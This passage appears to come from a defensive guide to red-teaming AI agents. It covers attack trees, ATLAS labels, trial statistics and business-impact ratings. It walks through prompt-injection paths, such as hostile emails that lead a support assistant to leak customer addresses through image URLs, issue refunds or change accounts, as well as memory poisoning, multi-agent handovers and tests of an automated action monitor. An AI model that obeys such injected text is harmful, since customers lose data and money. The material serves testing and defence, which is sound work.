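Even that covers only the branches someone has thought of. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, The Next Web reports. The hostile text arrived in a crafted link to a genuine Microsoft domain, so the attacker didn't need Copilot's search to retrieve a hostile email. TechRadar describes three chained flaws that could do little harm separately. The last used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to get around the page's security policy. Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia had published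 a year earlier, so a red team drawing the tree in 2025 could have entered each approved domain as an untested branch.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, attach numbers to such trees. They model a hospital assistant that connects a language model to patient records, using an attack-defence tree, which includes defences on the branches. Each branch gets an exploitability value from version 3.1 of the CVSS severity scale. The value is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must take part. An easy remote attack that needs no account and no user action scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible in their model. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's account, the privileges factor falls to 0.62 and the score falls to 2.84.

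An OR node takes the highest value among its branches because the attacker will choose the easiest one. An AND node takes the lowest because the attacker must meet every requirement, including the hardest. Nagaraja and Bahsi also use an ordered AND for steps that must happen in sequence, and score it the same way as an ordinary AND. In one part of their tree, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, in any of five ways, and then inject a hostile prompt.

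| Way to control what reaches the model (OR) | No added defences | Only computers secured | All five secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's computer | 3.89 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Be a malicious user | 2.84 | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.90 |
| **Easiest remaining way** | **3.89** | **2.84** | **1.62** |

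Securing computers cuts the computer branch from 3.89 to 1.62, but the whole path falls only to 2.84 because the attacker can take over an account instead. Removing the computer branch entirely would also give 2.84. Hardening the model's handling of prompts while leaving all five ways open lowers the path to 2.22, and may cost less than securing the computers on the paper's cost scale.

The tree's structure is more trustworthy than its numbers. Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow the values from published vulnerabilities in other products they judge similar, so nobody has measured how easy these steps are in a hospital assistant. The rule for AND nodes also ignores the number of steps, so a path with six easy steps scores the same as a path with one, although each extra step is another chance for the attack to fail.

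Another scoring rule can hide an open branch of the tree. The injection step counts as complex if at least half of the routes leading to it are complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count a tie as complex, but doing so lowers the score. In one of their examples, an attacker has two easy routes and the defender hardens one of them. The score for the injection step then falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the other route is as easy as before. They use the scores mainly to compare repairs, but this rule can make a partial repair look more complete than it is. A red team that uses the method should score the injection step separately for each route.

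### Mapping a path to MITRE ATLAS

Many reports label attacks with technique names from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, which changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. An undated description from EC-Council, which trains security staff, lists 170 techniques and 57 case studies. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives the current release as 2026.05, last modified on 27 May 2026. But MITRE now publishes monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), so that release is probably out of date by December 2026. A team should check the ATLAS site on the day it labels the attacks and write the release number beside the labels.

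The main benefit of using ATLAS is a shared vocabulary. A bank with reports from three different red teams can see that all three used the same technique and look up published cases of it. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. EchoLeak by itself would support only "demonstrated", since nobody has reported malicious use. A "realized" technique may still fail against the bank's own system, because the grade applies to the technique in general.

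The mapping loses most of what makes a path useful to an engineer. A list of techniques for EchoLeak might contain indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration through a web request. It wouldn't show which came first, and it would leave out the employee's question, the borrowed read access and the approved Teams service. ATLAS version 5.0.0 includes 26 mitigations, but they are general and don't show which safeguard failed in a particular product.

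MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (MITRE CTID, 2026) investigated attacks on the open-source agent OpenClaw. It mapped the behaviour to ATLAS, then drew the attacks as a flow, and used both to identify the chokepoints, meaning the techniques that attackers rely on.

Ravia has a different complaint about catalogues, that their categories are too broad. He classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection under OWASP's list but argues that defenders need narrower names. He compares the problem to buffer overflows, an old family of software flaws, where naming one type, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific defence against it. Ravia's employer sells protection against the category he proposes, so he has an interest in the name catching on. His argument is still sound, because a filter designer can do more with the description "outside text directs the use of internal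 data" than with "prompt injection".

The red team should write the attack steps first, then put an ATLAS label beside any step that has one. Some steps, such as a browser loading an image as designed, will have none, and the team shouldn't force a label onto them.

### Accidents, delays and chains of agents

Some harmful sequences have no attacker. Suppose two of the shop's customers are called Maria Santos. One asks for a copy of her invoice, the lookup tool returns both records, and the agent sends her the other woman's invoice, with the other woman's address on it. Nagaraja and Bahsi allow for such cases in their tree, where a bug or logic flaw, as well as manipulation, can send a task to the wrong place.

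The first entry changes from an attacker to an ordinary customer, so this isn't strictly an attack path, but the other four entries work unchanged. The boundary lies between two customers' data, the authority is the agent's right to open any record, the condition is a shared name, and the evidence is in the lookup and email logs. An exploitability value would make no sense because nobody is making an effort to exploit anything. The owner needs to know how often two customers share a name. The team should also check whether someone could create the condition deliberately, such as by opening an account under another customer's name. If so, the same steps also form an attack path, and the finding should describe both the accident and the attack.

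When the harm comes well after the untrusted input, a technique name may describe only part of the attack. For example, an accounts assistant might keep notes between conversations. On 3 March it reads an email forged to look like a supplier's and saves the "new" bank details. On 24 March an accountant asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and it pays the attacker. ATLAS has a technique for poisoning an agent's memory, which covers the first step, and another for poisoning a conversation thread. MITRE added both in version 5.0.0, but neither covers the payment.

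The saving of the false note and the later payment belong in one finding. The note does no harm by itself, and paying an account from saved details is part of the assistant's job. The record should treat them as separate steps and list the conditions that connect them: the note survives for three weeks, nobody corrects it, and the assistant retrieves it. The two steps may also happen under different users' authority. If staff share the memory, one employee's session might save the note and another's might make the payment, though the second employee has never seen the email.

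Evidence is harder to keep over such a period. If the company deletes its logs after 14 days, it loses the record of the forged email entering memory before the money is sent. A red team with one week can't wait until 24 March, but it can save the note, open a new session and move the test system's clock forward, as long as the team states in the finding that it simulated the delay. The simulation would not show whether an employee would have noticed the false details in the meantime.

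When an attack path runs through several agents, the origin of an instruction gets lost. A company might have one agent that reads suppliers' websites, another that plans purchases and a third that places orders. Hostile text on a website enters the first agent's summary, the planner turns it into a task, and the purchasing agent receives that task from an agent it normally obeys. Each handover needs its own row in the record, showing what one agent passed to the next, under whose permission, and whether any label still marked the text as coming from an outside website. If one agent belongs to another company, the team may see only its input and output, and should mark the step between as inferred.

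Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a related attack, the agent-in-the-middle, in which someone replaces or impersonates one of the agents and feeds false data to the others. One of their defences is a digital signature on each agent's responses. That would expose an impostor, but it wouldn't help the company in this example, because the agent that read the website is genuine and would sign its summary. If the finding said only that "a compromised agent sent a false message", engineers could spend a month adding signatures without closing the attack path.

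## Evidence that an attack path works: repeated trials, duplicates and negative results

A transcript of one session can prove that every step of an attack path happened once, but it is weak evidence that the path will work again, because a model's outputs vary. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed against the same model on which they had previously worked. Against the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half worked again.

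A failed rerun doesn't invalidate the first success, because a stranger who gets one forbidden refund keeps the money. But the shop would respond differently to an attack that works half the time than to one that works once in 500 attempts, and a single transcript looks the same in both cases.

### What to keep from each trial

The team should keep the tool-call log of every trial, including the failures. The agent's final answer can't replace the log, because most attacks in the competition counted as successes only if that answer looked ordinary to the user. If the team uses an AI model to carry out the attacks, that model's account isn't proof either. Dos Santos (2026) warns in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, a paper on ordinary penetration testing, that a fluent story about a critical flaw may rest on input that the target had already made harmless.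 His software withholds any claim that doesn't cite recorded evidence, such as a web request and its response. He tested the software with only one run per condition, so the case for requiring such evidence rests mostly on common sense.

The test configuration belongs with the logs. The documentation for *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, is a good model. It lists the evaluation's version, the agent's tools, the defensive prompt setting and the number of samples, 35 with an injection and 10 without. The harmless samples show whether the test reports attacks that never happened. The test also plants canaries, which are secret values with no legitimate use, so a canary in the agent's output is clear evidence of a leak.

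The team should define success before the first trial. In finding SA-07, where a hostile email made the support assistant leak a customer's details, success meant that the details reached the testers' server. Counting every draft that contained the details would have included drafts that nobody opened. The choice of denominator can affect the success rate even more. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Participants submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, so dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

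The record should also state who or what judged success. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and in 34 an AI judge assessed the wording of the final answer. AI judges add randomness. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had AI judges assess jailbreaks ten times, and counting only those that passed all ten times lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the researchers turned off the judges' randomness, so the judges had caused it. The test set was so small that one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points. Requiring ten passes out of ten is also too strict for a finding, since an attacker may need only one success.

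A judge's mistakes matter most when successes are rare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the measured success rate as the true rate times the share of real successes the judge marks as successes, plus the failure rate times the share of failures it marks as successes. If an attack works in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge marks 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures as successes, it will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones. A red team can avoid most of this error by choosing a success criterion that code can check.

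Chouldechova and colleagues add that nobody can correct most counting problems afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. They had to run new experiments for their paper because reanalysing existing logs wasn't enough.

### How much 14 successes in 20 trials can show

SA-07 records 14 successes in 20 trials, an observed rate of 70%. The true rate could be well above or below that, and a 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. If many teams ran such tests and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

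(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For SA-07, the interval is (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or about 48% to 85%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every trial has the same result because it gives a range of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this can easily happen in a small test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real data and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results.

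The owner of the support assistant can act on a range as wide as 48% to 85%. Even at 48%, a stranger who sends two emails is more likely than not to get someone's address. A result of 140 successes in 200 trials would narrow the range to 63–76%, but the owner would still block outside images that day.

The interval applies only to the email and configuration the team tested. If the team had sent four different emails five times each, it couldn't have treated the 20 results as independent, because trials of the same email tend to turn out alike. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which has AI models play strategic games, the intervals became wider by a median factor of 4.1 when the analysis allowed for trials that shared a prompt and a game. A team that uses several emails should therefore give the count for each one as well as the total.

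A total can also mislead when the team tries some emails more often than others. Suppose one email works in 45 of 90 attempts, and ten others fail on their only attempt. The pooled success rate is 45%, but the average of the 11 emails' individual success rates is under 5%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, keeps attempts and cases separate for this reason.

### When the attacker can try again

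An attacker who can send 50 emails needs only one to work. If each email has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Published measurements are often lower than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. VentureBeat reports the figures for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 5.

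| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within more attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The most likely explanation is that the average combines targets with very different success rates. Suppose an attack works 20% of the time against one system in ten and never works against the other nine. The average is 2%, but 50 attempts against a randomly chosen system have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The 64% figure is far too high for nine of those systems and too low for the tenth, where at least one success is almost certain. The shop should base its estimate on repeated trials against its own agent rather than on a published average.

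Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each failure, which can raise the chance of success, or when the shop blocks the sender after the tenth email, which ends the attack. *Cortex* counts an adaptive attack with many steps as one trial with a fixed budget. A red team that follows this rule would report "3 successes in 10 searches of up to 50 attempts each" rather than "3 in 500", which would greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

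Leaving out the number of attempts can make a comparison of success rates misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method was counted as successful if at least one of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the second got only one response per request. With 392 independent attempts, a method that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

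### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a negative result from repeated trials. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

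An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a small success rate. If the true rate were just over 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty, so 0.4% is the 95% upper limit. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit when there are no successes.

But ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. The 0.4% figure is reasonable for further attempts on the same scenarios. A company that wants to know about new scenarios of the same kind should use 4%, though this is a little conservative because it ignores the nine repeats of each scenario.

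The evaluation is stronger because Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and Anthropic published the software versions. The same attacks also succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. Without that comparison, a reader couldn't rule out that the attacks were broken.

However, the result is weak evidence that auto mode works. With auto mode and other safeguards off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in only 0.09% of attempts on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would produce no successes about half the time, so auto mode had very little to stop. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the reported results, so the test didn't cover an attacker who practises on the target.

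Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, a researcher's targeted attack on auto mode succeeded in most runs of a small sample, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. But Willison, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection. The two results are compatible because the researcher used a kind of attack that the 72 scenarios didn't represent.

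A negative result in one setting may not hold when the same model is used in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded in the graphical interface. The number of trials also limits what a negative result can show. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, which leaves an upper limit of about 2.3% on the success rate.

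A red team working for one client will usually have far fewer trials. If all 20 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The same arithmetic affects how many trials a retest needs. The team should report "no successes in 20 attempts with these three emails" and give the configuration, because calling the system "not vulnerable" would go far beyond what they tested.

### Thousands of attacks, few new ideas

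A large number of successes can also mislead. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They ran both against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and hijacked 33%.

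He and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. The most successful attack hijacked 19 tasks on the copy trained on the larger collection and 11 on the other copy.

They think this happened because the tools kept rewording a few strategies. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which a tool can produce without changing its strategy. To test this explanation, He and colleagues used AI models to sort the attacks by strategy and to rate how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. For both tools, the rating soon stopped rising as the collection of attacks grew. They haven't checked the AI ratings against human ones, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

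The sample is also small. The 95% intervals for 19 and 11 out of 40 are about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%, which overlap. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. The study is good evidence that a larger collection needn't give a better defence, but not that it usually gives a worse one. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, sensibly suggests asking vendors who boast of testing against thousands of successful attacks how many were really the same attack.

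PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack tool an extra reward for successes that known strategies don't explain, then trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. The researchers tested it against ready-made attacks and an attacker that rewrote its text up to 248 times per task.

| Model | Defence | Ready-made attacks, average success | Tasks hijacked by the persistent attacker, out of 40 |
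|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, an earlier defence | 0.5% | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 47.3% | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2.2% | 4 |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally effective against ready-made attacks, but the persistent attacker hijacked six times as many tasks with SecOPD as with PIPETTE. A team that reports "99.5% of attacks failed" should therefore state which kind of attacker it imitated.

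The two columns aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B on them. The persistent attacker could also see the agent's tool calls, which a stranger emailing a shop normally can't. But it used a small AI model to write its attacks, and a stronger one might do better.

### When several attacks make one finding

Attempts belong in one finding if they follow the same attack path and the same control fails, however many wordings work. A team that gets forbidden refunds with 35 versions of a complaint should report one finding and state that 35 wordings worked, because separate findings would fill the owner's queue with copies of the same repair. If the company that trained the model plans to retrain it, the team should send all 35 wordings, grouped by strategy, because variety matters for retraining.

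Comparing the text of attacks is a poor way to group them. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies from their data for each model and scenario, but a copy with one comma changed still counts as new. They also found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios. Those scenarios involved different tasks and harmful actions, so a red team that merged the 63 attacks because they looked alike could hide up to 21 separate problems.

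A borderline pair from the imaginary shop shows how the rule works. The same hostile paragraph triggers a refund from an emailed complaint and from a product review. Both attacks succeed because the shop lets the agent pay without a person's approval, but the rule gives two findings because the attack paths are separate. Requiring approval should fix both, but if the shop filtered incoming email instead, it could close a merged finding while the review route stayed open. The report should link the two findings and say that they share a control gap, so that nobody counts the gap twice.

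In the other pair, one email obtains a $180 refund and another obtains $450 by the same steps. The shop's limit for automatic payment is $200. The $450 refund shows that the limit also failed, so these are again two findings under the rule. If the second refund were $190, there would be only one. If the team merged the two findings, an engineer might repair the limit and close the case while strangers could still collect $180 at a time.

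## Business impact: what connected tools and data make possible

The attack in finding SA-07 succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, so the owner of the support assistant can see that it works, but not what its business impact would be. Business impact is the loss that the organisation or other people would suffer if someone used the attack path. It differs from the technical effect, which is what the system did. In SA-07, the technical effect is that a staff member's browser sent a customer's address to an outside server. The business impact is that strangers could learn where customers live, and the company would have to deal with the complaints and the regulator.

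Likelihood is also separate from impact. An injection that triggers a forbidden $200 refund costs the imaginary shop $200 each time it works, whether it works in 2% of attempts or 70%. If the team lowers the impact because the attack rarely succeeds, and the severity rating also accounts for likelihood, the report counts the low success rate twice.

Harm to people outside the organisation is part of the impact but needs its own line, because it can be far greater than the company's loss. A customer hiding from a violent former partner could be in danger if her address leaked, while the company might lose only her business.

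Microsoft's severity classification for online services comes closest to a published definition of business impact. It sorts data into four classes. The top class is data whose improper disclosure, modification or destruction would cause "significant business harm" to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. The second is data whose compromise would cause moderate harm, and the other two are internal business data and public data. The definition is useful because it covers altered and destroyed data as well as leaks, but it gives no figure for "significant" and has no measure for money paid out.

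Two of Microsoft's examples also show why an attack's technical effect is a poor guide to the loss it causes. In both, an attacker makes an unauthorised change to someone's account. Adding a personal note does little harm, but replacing the user's email address lets the attacker take over the account.

### From access to losses

To work out the impact, the team starts by identifying all the data a hijacked assistant could read and all the actions it could take.

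1. List every source the assistant can read and every action it can take. Work from its permissions, because the assistant may not have used all of them during the test.
2. Note whose identity each tool uses. A lookup tool that runs under the customer's own login can open one record. Under a shared company account, it may open all of them.
3. List the routes out, such as email, links, outside images and other agents that receive the assistant's output.
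4. Mark each action as reversible or not, and note how long a reversal takes.
5. Mark whether each action affects one user or several.
6. Translate the effects into records exposed, money moved, hours of lost service, legal duties and injury to people.

*Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks by Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), supports the first step. They count the tools in an agent's declared toolset, regardless of how often the agent calls them, and track which agents depend on one another. In their simulation of 17 agents, six depended directly or indirectly on the one that failed, so a red team that stopped at the failed agent's output would have missed all six.

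A yes-or-no mark oversimplifies reversibility. Staff can restore a changed email address in a minute, but before they do, the attacker may have ordered goods with the customer's saved card. Nobody can take back a home address once a stranger has it. The mark for whether an attack affects one user or several can also mislead, because an assistant with shared memory may repeat one customer's false information to everyone else.

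When an agent can move money, the team should look for whatever would stop the payments. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026) describes a platform that lets AI agents trade cryptocurrency from a user's account without a built-in loss limit. The only cap is the one the user sets on the subaccount, so the same hijacked agent could lose $500 for one user and $50,000 for another.

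Legal duties depend on the country, and the company's lawyers should decide which ones apply. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A red team that extracts invented customers' details has not caused such a breach. If the team finds in the logs that someone has already extracted real customers' details, the lawyers need to know that day.

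The red team usually can't estimate losses alone, because it doesn't know what a day without the assistant costs or how many orders could be refunded. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of the business line assign the impact and the chief risk officer countersign it. That suits a bank, but in a smaller company the system's owner could supply the figures and the red team could check that they match the permissions it found.

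### One injection in three deployments

Suppose an attacker has an old list of email addresses that includes 800 of the company's 40,000 customers. For each of these customers, he sends the support assistant an email with instructions to look up the customer, put her details into an image URL, replace the email address and bank account on her record, and refund her last order.

The company could have deployed the assistant in three ways, all using the same model and the same staff preview that loads outside images. Deployment A answers from public help pages only. Deployment B is the system in SA-07, which reads customer records, and that data can leave through the preview. Deployment C can also issue refunds and change account details without approval. Its refunds go to the bank account on the customer's record and are limited to $200 each, with no daily limit.

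| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Help pages and the email it is answering | Also any customer's record | Same as B |
| Can do | Draft a reply | Draft a reply | Also pay refunds and change accounts |
| Technical effect | A strange draft; the image request carries no customer data | Customers' addresses and phone numbers reach the attacker | Same as B; refunds and control of accounts also go to the attacker |
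| Reversible? | Yes, staff delete the draft | No | Accounts yes, refunds sometimes, disclosure no |
| Confined to one user? | Yes | No | No |
| Records exposed | None | Up to 800 | Up to 800 |
| Money moved | None | None directly | Up to $48,000 in refunds |
| Lost service | A few minutes of staff time | 25 staff hours for each day the assistant is off | Same as B, plus restoring up to 800 accounts |
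| Legal duties | Probably none | Probably notifying the regulator and customers | Same as B, plus repaying customers for any losses |
| Injury to people | Only if staff send a dangerous reply | Possible for someone whose address must stay secret | Same as B |

The $48,000 estimate is based on each of the 800 customers having one order open to refund, worth $60 on average. The 25 hours are based on 300 emails a day and five extra minutes for each reply that staff write without the assistant. Both are upper estimates, since a staff member might notice the hostile emails early. A daily refund limit of $2,000 would cut the first day's maximum loss from $48,000 to $2,000 without any change to the model.

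Deployment B is the easiest to underrate because none of its actions look dangerous. Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmarks for impact range from agents that only retrieve information, through agents that advise a human decision-maker, to agents that write directly to a trading system without a human check. Deployments A and C fit near the two ends. Deployment B also only retrieves information and drafts text, but it can cause an irreversible loss. The benchmarks don't account for agents that can access private data and have a way to send it out.

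In deployment C, the account change does more damage than the refund. It redirects the refund and also lets the attacker reset the customer's password and shop with her saved card. The table leaves out those purchases because their value depends on controls in the online shop, which the red team in this example did not test.

### Why impact belongs to a deployment

The comparison supports a more general argument:

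1. A business impact is a loss to somebody.
2. Hostile text can cause a loss only through what the system reads, does or sends, or through people who act on its answers.
3. All of these can differ between deployments that use the same model and receive the same text.
4. The impact therefore belongs to the text in a particular deployment, and nobody can assign one to the text alone.

Microsoft likewise rates a prompt injection by its security impact. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, also assesses threats by type of use, such as chatbot or agent, and by design choices such as access to resources.

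The second premise is open to question. If a jailbreak makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the explanation is dangerous wherever the model gives it, and connected tools matter little. The argument still technically applies, because somebody has to act on the answer, but a deployment's owner can do little to change that impact. The company that trained the model has to consider every deployment at once, so it makes sense for the company to treat the jailbreak itself as the problem. The premise does hold for injections that misuse tools and data, such as the one in SA-07.

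Impact ratings can go out of date because companies keep adding tools. A report that gives deployment A a low impact in November may be badly out of date by March, when the company connects customer records, and the engineers may have closed the finding by then. This is a serious problem, but rating every chatbot as if it could already issue refunds would be a poor solution, because the owner would have trouble telling which urgent findings describe losses that can already happen.

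The report should rate the present deployment and attach a condition, such as "If the assistant gains access to customer records, treat this finding as open and assess it again before launch." If a new tool already has a launch date, the report should give the impact both with and without it, because the repair may not be finished by then.

A condition is only useful if someone notices when it is met, and Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest automating that check. Their system scans an agent's configuration whenever someone changes it, recalculates the agent's risk and blocks the agent from running if its validation isn't current. They have tested the system only in simulation, and it would miss a tool that someone connected without declaring it. A company that can't build such a system could add a line to its launch checklist for checking the condition.

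### Demonstrated, inferred and speculative impact

Red teams test with invented customers on copies of live systems, so they usually demonstrate a technical effect and infer most of the business impact. This is legitimate as long as readers can tell what was demonstrated and what was inferred. The impact entry in SA-07 doesn't make this clear enough, because it uses "could" both for the exposure of addresses, which follows closely from the trials, and for regulatory action, which depends on someone using the attack.

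| Kind of impact | What the team has | Wording for deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Evidence from trials | "In 14 of 20 trials, an invented customer's address and phone number reached our server." |
| Inferred | Trial results plus known facts about the live system | "The live lookup tool has the same permissions, so the attack should expose any customer whose email address the attacker knows. We did not try it on real customers." |
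| Speculative | A possibility that nobody has checked | "If the lookup tool accepts a blank search, one email might expose all 40,000 customers. We did not test this." |

The report should state demonstrated impact in the past tense, with a count. It should list the facts behind any inferred impact so that the owner can correct them. For example, the team might infer from deployment C's missing daily limit that an attacker could collect $48,000, and the owner might reply that the payment provider allows only 50 refunds an hour. The team would then lower its estimate.

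The severity rating should be based on demonstrated and inferred impact. The report can also include speculative impact if it says how to test it. An engineer could try the blank search in a few minutes, and the result could raise the number of people at risk from 800 to 40,000, so the team should ask for that check before it issues the report.

### Harmful content as an impact

Deployment A has no private records to leak and no money to pay out, so the worst it can do is give someone harmful information. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of such content issues. It decides whether they are in scope by considering the depth of the model's response, whether the information is already available and the nature of the user's interaction. A red team can use all three criteria, but an "in scope" label doesn't help the owner decide whether to fix a harmful answer or a data leak first.

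The list of losses in the sixth step of the procedure does help here, because it includes injury to people. For the shop's agent and the cleaning products, the impact is that a customer, or someone else in the house, breathes a toxic gas. How often the agent gives the advice belongs in the trials entry. If 4 of 100 test answers recommend the dangerous mixture and 50 customers ask each month, about two customers a month will get that advice. The team can't know how many would follow it, and should say so.

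Published content categories don't fit accidents like this one well. Microsoft's category for false information covers only content created with intent to deceive, and the shop's agent has no such intent. The closest match is the self-harm category, which also covers content that encourages behaviour likely to cause physical injury. An engineer who saw only the label "self-harm" would look for the wrong problem, so the finding should describe the injury in plain words.

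Some content harms can't be seen in a single conversation. One on Microsoft's list is unequal treatment of people because of characteristics such as race or religion. Suppose the shop's agent offers refunds less often to customers with foreign names, but each refusal looks reasonable by itself. To demonstrate the impact, the team has to send complaints that differ only in the customer's name, compare the results, and then estimate from the shop's records how many customers lost money.

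### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves who had hijacked an AI tool stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The size of the loss is well documented, but it is much harder to establish how much the AI tool contributed to it.

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters story about the company's initial report, gives the order of events. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance detected this, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the breach had exposed team members' roles. In September, a second engineer, who was job hunting, went through a fake interview and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

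On 29 October, the attackers used one wallet developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against Binance's wallet-signing service, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. They stole the first 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes.

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft, urges crypto industry to block transactions* that Binance shut down for several days and used its reserves to replace the stolen coins. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. An impact entry for such a theft should give the loss both before and after recovery, because nobody could have counted on the recovery. It should also include harm to outsiders. The FBI blames a North Korean group, though North Korea denies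 the accusation, and Greig quotes a former FBI deputy director as saying that the country uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction.

Several commentators blamed AI for the theft, though they meant different things. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported an expert's warning on 30 October, four days before Binance published its findings. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said AI was making hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

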